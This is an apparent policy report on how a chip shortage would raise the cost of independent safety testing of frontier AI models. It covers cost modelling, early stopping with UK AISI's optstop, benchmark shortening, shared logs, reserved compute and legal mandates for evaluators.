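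Earlier changes in the pace of AI progress give mixed evidence on whether a chip shortage would slow developers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This suggests that a new method can matter a great deal. But *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that the model improved so much partly because it was bigger than its predecessors. If so, progress would slow again as compute returned to its usual trend.

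AI can also speed up researchers' work more than it speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making research staff five times faster would double the overall pace of progress. Faster researchers presumably still have to wait for experiments to run, and they would wait longer if computing power stopped growing. AI agents that do research need chips too. According to Soni, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. In a shortage, those agents would compete for chips with the experiments they were designing.

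So frontier AI would probably slow during a long shock but not stop. The square-root rule is a reasonable middle case, but it is Gan's assumption, and the true relationship could be noticeably stronger or weaker.

### When a slower frontier makes up for higher prices

A shortage makes each token more expensive, but it also delays the models that need the longest tests. A simple example shows which effect is larger. It assumes that:

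- An evaluator can just afford a sound test of today's best model, and its budget doesn't change.
- The number of tasks and attempts stays the same, and the tokens per attempt rise in step with the newest model's time horizon.
- Without a shock, the horizon doubles every four months and the price per token stays where it is.
- The shock doubles the price per token at once, and the price stays there.
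- No cap stops the evaluator from buying all the tokens it can pay for.

Four months is slightly faster than UK AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7.

Without a shock, the horizon doubles every four months, so a sound test costs 8 times as much at the end of the year as at the start. With a shock, the doubled price alone doubles the cost of the test. The total increase then stays below 8 times only if the horizon doubles fewer than two times in the year, which requires a doubling time of more than six months. If tokens rise more slowly than task length, with an exponent of 0.7, the doubling time must exceed 7.6 months for the test to cost less than it would without a shock.

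Put another way, doubling the price does as much harm as one more doubling of the horizon. The shock must therefore put the frontier at least four months behind schedule before the evaluator is any better off. In general, if the price rises by a factor of $p$, the horizon normally doubles every $d$ months, and tokens rise with task length to the power $\alpha$, the frontier must be behind by more than

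$$\frac{d}{\alpha}\,\log_2 p \ \text{ months}$$

This comes to four months for a doubled price, eight months for a fourfold rise, and 5.7 months for a doubled price with an exponent of 0.7. A shock that lasts less than four months can't narrow the gap while prices are high, because even a complete stop in development would delay the frontier by less than four months.

Gan's square-root rule gives an estimate of how far behind developers would fall. The estimate assumes that developers planned to double their compute every six months but it stays flat, that chips don't wear out, and that research keeps its share of compute. By the earlier formula for a halt in deliveries, a developer has $2^{-t/6}$ of its planned compute after $t$ months, so it works at $2^{-t/12}$ of its planned pace. Its pace averages 72% of the planned pace in the first year and 36% in the second.

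| Months since deliveries stopped | Cost without a shock | Cost with a shock | Cost with a shock, by Gan's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 18 | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| 24 | 64 | 19 | 27 |

All costs are multiples of the cost before the shock. A sound test costs slightly more after one year than it would have without the shock, the same after about 13 months, and much less after two years.

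The last column follows Gan's model more closely. In that model, each level of capability takes a fixed amount of accumulated research to reach, however late the developer starts on it. A delayed developer is still working on problems it had planned to solve with less compute, so it falls behind a little less. The break-even point moves to between 14 and 15 months, but the overall pattern stays the same.

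Even in the favourable case, testing doesn't catch up. After two years of stopped deliveries, a sound test needs 19 times the evaluator's budget. That is much better than 64 times, but at the start the budget covered the test. For testing to catch up, the evaluator's budget would have to grow faster than what a test needs, or the frontier would have to almost stop advancing.

A developer's own testers would need the same increase in tokens, though they would not pay the higher market price for compute. After a year of flat compute, a sound test would need about 4.5 times as many tokens as at the start. If in-house testing used 1% of the developer's chips before the shock, it would need about 4.5% by the end of that year, when every other team would also be short of chips.

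### What would change the result

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the simpler version of the calculation. Costs are now multiples of the evaluator's budget, because the budget changes in one row.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 8 | 64 |
| Basic shock | 9 | 19 |
| Price rises fivefold instead of doubling | 22 | 47 |
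| Price rises tenfold | 45 | 95 |
| Price doubles and the evaluator's budget halves | 18 | 38 |
| Developer moves half of its customers' compute to research | 12 | 30 |
| Better methods make research 60% faster throughout | 22 | 73 |
| Pace depends less on compute ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) | 11 | 34 |
| Pace is proportional to compute ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 6 | 8 |

The gap could easily narrow or widen in the first year. It would narrow if the price rose by less than about 80%, or if research depended more on compute than Gan assumes. It would widen considerably if the evaluator also lost half its funding.

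The two-year result is harder to reverse. The price would have to rise nearly sevenfold, or better methods would have to make research about 55% faster than planned for the whole two years. Under Gan's clock, the price would have to rise nearly fivefold, or the speed-up would have to be about 57%. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that speed-ups of this size can happen. But the four-month doubling time may already include much of that acceleration, and the required speed-up would have to be in addition to it.

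The duration of the shock matters most. An evaluator pays the higher price immediately, while the developer's delay grows each month. After three months, the evaluator pays nearly twice what it would have paid without a shock, and the frontier is only about a week behind. If deliveries resumed after six months and prices fell back, a sound test would cost 2.4 times as much as at the start instead of 2.8. So even a short shock could leave evaluators slightly better off once it was over, unless developers received the delayed chips all at once and made up the lost time.

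The assumption that prices would stay constant without a shock may also be too pessimistic. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. If a year without a shock would have brought a similar saving, and the shock prevented all of it, an evaluator paying double today's price would pay 3.3 times what it had expected. The frontier would then have to be seven months behind, which would take about 18 months of stopped deliveries.

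The example also leaves out what evaluators could do with more time, even without more computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. An evaluator without hard enough tasks needs new ones more than it needs tokens, and slower frontier development gives it more time to create them from the first month, whatever happens to prices.

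### Testing older capabilities gets cheaper

The example follows the newest model, which is the most expensive to test. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk given within a year of the first reasoning models, Ben Cottier said that testing new capabilities thoroughly was becoming more expensive, perhaps on the order of millions of dollars a year. But he also pointed out that once a model had reached a given level of performance, the price of that performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

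Later data support the second trend, though estimates of its speed still differ. MIRI calculated in August 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's main index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Averaging the data another way, without an unusual set of early results, gives a factor of 27.

If a frontier test costs $1 million today and the cost of the same performance falls 27-fold in a year, an evaluator could run the test a year from now for about $37,000, on a newer, cheaper model with similar abilities. A university group that can't afford to test the newest models could still study what the best models could do a year earlier.

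Cottier doubted that prices would keep falling this quickly, and a shortage is another reason to doubt it. MIRI attributes the decline to smaller models, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Without new chips, hardware improvements would mostly stop, and scarcity would push up the rent on existing chips. Developers could still make models smaller and improve their algorithms, and they would have more reason to, because a model that needs half the computing power frees chips for other uses.

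The decline in cost would therefore probably slow but continue. If the rent on chips tripled and everything else improved as usual, a 27-fold fall would become a 9-fold fall, and a year later the $1 million test would cost about $111,000. Losing the hardware improvements would raise the cost further, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the decline comes from hardware.

Cheap tests of older capabilities wouldn't replace tests of the newest models. An evaluator that waits a year for the price to fall learns about a danger after the original model has been in use for a year. By then, criminals can also get the cheaper model with the same abilities. Cottier concluded that the expensive tests are worth paying for because they show what will soon be cheap and widespread.

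A shortage could lengthen that warning. If a dangerous capability normally becomes 27 times cheaper in a year but only 9 times cheaper in a year of shortage, the same 27-fold drop in cost would take about 18 months instead of 12. Evaluators and governments would have six more months to prepare, provided that someone had paid for the original test.

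## What could protect independent testing in a shortage

Evaluators can prepare for a chip shortage by reducing the computing power their tests need and by securing computing power in advance. The first is easier to start with, because evaluators can usually do it without permission from a developer or a government.

### Stopping a test early

Evaluators usually decide before a test how many times to run each task, so they may run a task ten times even when the model passes it every time. UK AISI's free program optstop ends parts of a test once the results are clear enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, so an unnecessary run wastes more computing power than it used to. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) of UK AISI describes the statistics and trial results.

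The program uses credible intervals. A 97% credible interval is a range that has a 97% probability of containing the true success rate, given the results so far and the assumptions of the statistical model. A test runs as follows:

1. The evaluator divides the test into groups, usually one model on one set of tasks, and shuffles the tasks.
2. After each attempt, the program recalculates the interval for that task. Once the interval is narrower than the evaluator's limit, the program stops repeating the task.
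3. From time to time, the program combines the results for a whole group and calculates an interval for the model's average success rate. Tasks with few results borrow information from the others. Once this interval is narrow enough, the program ends the group, including any tasks it hasn't tried.
4. If an interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, the program can also stop, because more attempts would add little. It fits a straight line to the most recent widths and checks whether the line is nearly flat.
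5. If neither rule applies, the group runs to its planned end.

If the interval runs from $\theta_L$ to $\theta_U$, the rule on precision is

$$c\,(\theta_U - \theta_L) < \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the evaluator's limit and $c$ is normally 1. With a limit of 0.05, the program stops when it knows the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. When the estimated rate is below 1%, $c$ rises to 5, so the interval has to be five times narrower. The rule on shrinking also becomes five times stricter. Without this extra caution, a long run of failures could look like a precise result and end the test before a rare success.

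Pilditch tried the program in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, marks from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, run ten times each, for a total of about 2,000 trials. The program completed every trial but recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

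The pass-or-fail settings used MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, which are public sets of exam-style questions. The other settings used WritingBench, a public writing test. None of these tests involves long agent tasks. The newest model in the trials was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

Savings on long agent tasks would probably be smaller, because evaluators already make few attempts at them. The pass-or-fail settings stopped after roughly 320 to 820 trials. UK AISI's hacking set has only 355 trials per model, so the evaluator would have to run all or nearly all of them to get the same precision. If it accepted an error of 5 percentage points instead of 2.5, it would need about a quarter as many trials, or 80 to 205. If hacking scores vary about as much as exam scores, that would save between 40% and 80% of the attempts. An evaluator would have to save 67% of them to offset a tripled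 price.

Finer scoring would help more. The continuous scores saved 95% of trials on average, compared with 73% for pass-or-fail scores, because each result gives more information. For example, an evaluator could score a simulated network attack by how far the model got. The intervals call for some caution, though, because in one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

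### Shortening the benchmark

An evaluator can also drop some tasks. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs compares how much researchers have cut the compute for three kinds of test while keeping the models in much the same order.

| Kind of test | Reduction in compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed answers | 100 to 200 times | 100 questions replace MMLU's 14,000, with an error of about 2% |
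| Agent tasks | 2 to 3.5 times | Keep only tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time |
| Tasks that involve training a model | Almost none | No general method exists |

The agent method's reduction of 2 to 3.5 times would offset a price rise of the same size, so in principle an evaluator could absorb a tripled price with this method alone. The method is suitable for ranking models on familiar work, but it can't reliably show whether the newest model can do something no earlier model could. It discards the tasks that earlier agents seldom passed, and a new and dangerous capability would show up first on those tasks.

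Tests that involve training a model can become cheaper only by measuring less. PaperBench has a version that costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500. This version grades the agent's code without running it, so the evaluator does not learn whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

### Why rare successes are expensive to find

The extra caution in optstop never took effect in the nine main settings, because even the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 of 2,000 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, optstop stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%, so the saving in trials fell from 94% to about 55%.

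The difference matters a great deal for safety. If each trial has a 0.65% chance of success, an evaluator that stops after 120 trials has a 46% chance of seeing no successes. After 910 trials, that chance falls to 0.3%.

The released program might not give this protection by default. In the experiment, the caution applied when the estimated success rate was below 10%, but the default threshold is now 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would seem too high to trigger it. An evaluator looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

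Averages can hide rare successes too. Suppose a group contains 70 ordinary hacking tasks and one attack on a power grid. The program might establish the average success rate and stop testing the group after trying the grid attack only once or twice, or not at all. Giving that task its own group would prevent this but also remove most of the saving.

Some of the cost is unavoidable. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

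$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, evaluators need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At $10 each, those attempts cost $3,000 for a single task. If the price triples, the same money buys 100 attempts, and the chance of seeing a success falls to 63%.

Evaluators can sometimes get around this by splitting a task into stages. If an attack has five stages and the model passes each one 40% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. Twenty attempts at each stage would give a rough estimate of all five rates. If each stage takes a fifth of the tokens, these hundred short attempts use about as many tokens as 20 full ones. The estimate for the whole attack could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because errors in the five rates compound. Starting a model halfway through also leaves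 out the effects of mistakes it might have made earlier.

### Sharing results and dividing the work

Different groups often pay for the same test. The Hugging Face article describes a developer that runs a set of benchmarks, an academic group that repeats part of it, an auditor that pays for a third run and a journalist who pays for a fourth. Most publish only a final score, so nobody else can use the detailed results. The article recommends Every Eval Ever, a common format for test logs with tools that convert output from popular testing software, including UK AISI's.

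It also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods of shortening benchmarks combined, but it gives no calculation. The claim looks doubtful for agent tasks, where using a result twice halves the cost and shortening the benchmark saves at least as much. It is more convincing for tests that involve training a model, which nobody has found a general way to shorten.

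Logs of long attempts would be particularly useful in a shortage, because one well-funded institute could publish them and everyone else could use them to plot the whole capability curve. A university group could then spend its money on questions the institute hadn't asked.

Shared logs help less with an unreleased model, because none exist until someone tests it. Evaluators also have good reasons to keep some logs private. A record of a successful hacking attempt could help a criminal, and published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which makes those tasks useless for testing. Outsiders would have to rerun a random sample of the tests before relying on a developer's logs.

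Government institutes could also share the testing itself, much as UK AISI and Irregular did in their study of token budgets. Suppose two institutes each have enough compute for five attempts at a task. Separately, each has a 41% chance of seeing a break-in that works one time in ten. If they pool their attempts, the chance rises to 65%. They could instead split the tasks between them and double the tokens per attempt.

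The drawback of pooling is that two institutes that divide the work no longer check each other's results. If a software fault at one institute makes every attempt fail, the other will have no results that could reveal the mistake. Pooling would also achieve little if the developer made both institutes share one usage cap. Even without pooling, evaluators already divide the work to some extent without planning to. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of private evaluators that often concentrate on particular risks. If one of them lost its computing power, perhaps nobody else would be ready to test for the risk it covers.

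### Securing computing power in advance

More efficient tests reduce the computing power an evaluator needs, but it will still need some. The table compares four arrangements it could make before a shock to secure that supply. Reserved-contract costs use the six-year and one-year GB300 rents in Nishball and colleagues' illustration.

| Arrangement | What happens in a shock | Cost | Speed | Independence |
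|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned machines | They keep running but are hard to expand | High, mostly at the start | A year or more to build | High |
| Reserved contract | Chips and price are secure until it ends | $4.5 million to $7.6 million a year for 128 chips | Fast when chips are plentiful, slow when they aren't | Fairly high |
| Compute from the developer | The developer decides, unless it has made a binding promise | Little or nothing to the evaluator | Days | Low |
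| Legal priority | Evaluators move to the front of the queue but still have to pay | Falls mainly on the users they displace | Slow to enact, fast to use | High from developers, lower from government |

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* has the most complete plan for an evaluator to own its machines. It proposes a much larger version of CAISI with its own secure cluster, which it suggests could be as small as 128 to 512 chips. That many H100s could hold 12 to 51 copies of the 800-gigabyte model from the interpretability example. The whole centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

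Chips would probably account for little of that. Renting 512 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour costs about $11 million. Security is harder. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and the memo calls for a facility that could keep out hackers working for a hostile state. Without one, according to the memo, holding a frontier model at the centre would carry an unacceptable risk of theft. In the memo's schedule, construction starts only after about a year, and the centre reaches full capacity after 18 months or more. A government that waited for a shock before starting would be too late, and it would also have to find chips during the shortage.

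A reserved contract is quicker and needs no building, but 128 chips would still take between 30% and 50% of CAISI's budget of about $15 million. An evaluator can limit the risk of a badly timed renewal by splitting its chips among several contracts. With a single three-year contract, it has a 33% chance of having to renew all its chips during a one-year shock. With three such contracts that end a year apart, it would have to renew only a third of them during the shock. The average loss is the same, but the evaluator never loses everything at once. It should also find out whether the seller builds frontier models or depends on a customer that does.

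An evaluator testing an unreleased model usually needs to use the developer's chips, and the developer could promise enough capacity by setting aside a very small share of its total. Making 100 hacking attempts in three days takes 1.7 billion tokens a day, less than 0.01% of the traffic that OpenAI's interface was handling in March 2026. Ten evaluators each running that many attempts would use less than 0.1%, although tokens from a large new model take more computing power than average.

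A developer's promise of model access to an evaluator should specify a number of tokens per day over a stated number of days, rather than credits that lose value when prices rise. The developer would also have to keep the promise regardless of what the evaluator found.

With legal priority, a government could order sellers to serve evaluators before other customers. The UK's promise to UK AISI is a limited form of this, because it covers only public machines. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that the White House examine whether existing powers are sufficient for an AI emergency. One such power is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of others. An order could take effect quickly, but an evaluator that got its chips this way might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the government.

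### What dependence on developers looks like now

Developers already do most of the testing that the public hears about. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average about two per card.

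The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' reports, and some get money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of charities, companies and governments supplies much of the funding, which is more concentrated than chance would explain. The paper's data cover only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so the true network may be broader or more dependent than it appears. If a few funders cut their grants in the recession that might accompany a war over Taiwan, several evaluators could lose their income just as the price of compute rose.

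Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a way for developers to pay for testing without choosing who tests them. A law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance, and an independent administrator would select the evaluators, assign the work and pay them. The main precedent they cite is the US board that oversees company auditors, which collects compulsory fees from the audited companies. They warn against repeating the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take a security to another rating agency if the first refused it a top rating. The authors work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from such a fund.

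Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. The reserve could help a lot in a chip shortage, especially if the administrator held part of it as prepaid chip time or tokens.

Setting the fee as a share of a developer's compute spending could also protect the fund. Unlike a fixed fee, this fee would rise when chips became more expensive, at least once the developer's long contracts came up for renewal. For illustration, a fee of 0.1% of compute spending would have raised about $8 million from Anthropic alone in the first half of 2026, more than half of CAISI's annual budget.

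*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues instead for publicly funding institutes that are legally insulated from the companies they evaluate. This removes the dependence on developers, but CAISI's recent history suggests that public money can bring political interference. If an evaluator had both public money and a share of a compulsory fund, it would be harder for either the government or developers to cut off its resources.

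### Whether any rule guarantees computing power

No rule yet seems to give outside evaluators an enforceable right to a fixed amount of computing power. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires signatories to provide evaluators with adequate resources but doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. In a shortage, a developer could argue that a smaller allowance had become adequate.

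The Code also has a rule about test quality, which might be more useful. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must bring out a model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art. Examples include adjusting rate limits and the compute a model uses during the test. A test with a very small token budget would be hard to defend under that rule. But the methods must also match the means of likely attackers, and a developer could point out that attackers have less compute in a shortage too.

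The requirement for outside testing also has exceptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can do without independent evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A shortage that put evaluators out of business would make the second exception easier to claim.

In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's new act as the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits. California has since passed a law that lets the state approve independent evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it doesn't require developers to use them. A bill in Congress would require assessments of the largest developers every six months, which would increase demand for testing but not necessarily the supply of compute.

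The Illinois audits begin in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, but can insist that the auditor read them on the premises. The audit provisions don't mention computing power, and probably don't need to, because the auditor mostly reviews documents and controls to check whether the developer has followed the act and its own published safety framework.

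The act could still protect testing indirectly. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. If the framework promised outside testers a minimum number of tokens, the annual audit would check whether the testers got them. The promise would fit naturally in the section on adequate resources for evaluations in METR's (2025) template for such frameworks. A developer could withdraw the promise in a shortage, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

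The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 offers less protection. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But it is voluntary, so an auditor that ran out of tokens couldn't use it to demand more. Kalkar and colleagues consider the accord a form of self-regulation that could lower the value of independent checks.

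### Idle chips and other users

One objection to reserving chips for evaluators is that the chips would often stand idle, because much testing comes in bursts before a release. If an evaluator pays $2.50 an hour for chips around the clock and uses them 30% of the time, each hour of use costs $8.33. Renting as needed would be cheaper unless the market price more than tripled. For a small auditor, that is probably too much to pay for insurance against a shortage that may never happen.

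A larger institute can fill much of the time with work that has no deadline, such as interpretability research on open-weight models. It could also lend the chips to scientists on condition that it can take them back at short notice. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests CAISI could explore using the US government's pilot programme for a national computing reserve for extra capacity in an AI crisis.

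The loss to science would be small if evaluators recalled the chips only before major releases. Recalling 500 chips for three days would use 36,000 GPU-hours. Ten such recalls in a year would use 360,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.75% of Isambard-AI's annual supply. Researchers whose programs save their progress regularly would lose little beyond the waiting time.

The objection is stronger in a shock that lasts for years. Evaluators might then want the chips all the time, while scientists had no others to use. A government would have to decide whether another month of safety tests was worth more than another month of cancer research, and sometimes it wouldn't be. The government could at least avoid building a large public reserve for tests of closed models, which need the developer's help anyway. A developer's promise of tokens would suit those tests better, and no chips would sit idle, because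 the developer could use them to serve customers until an evaluator needed them.
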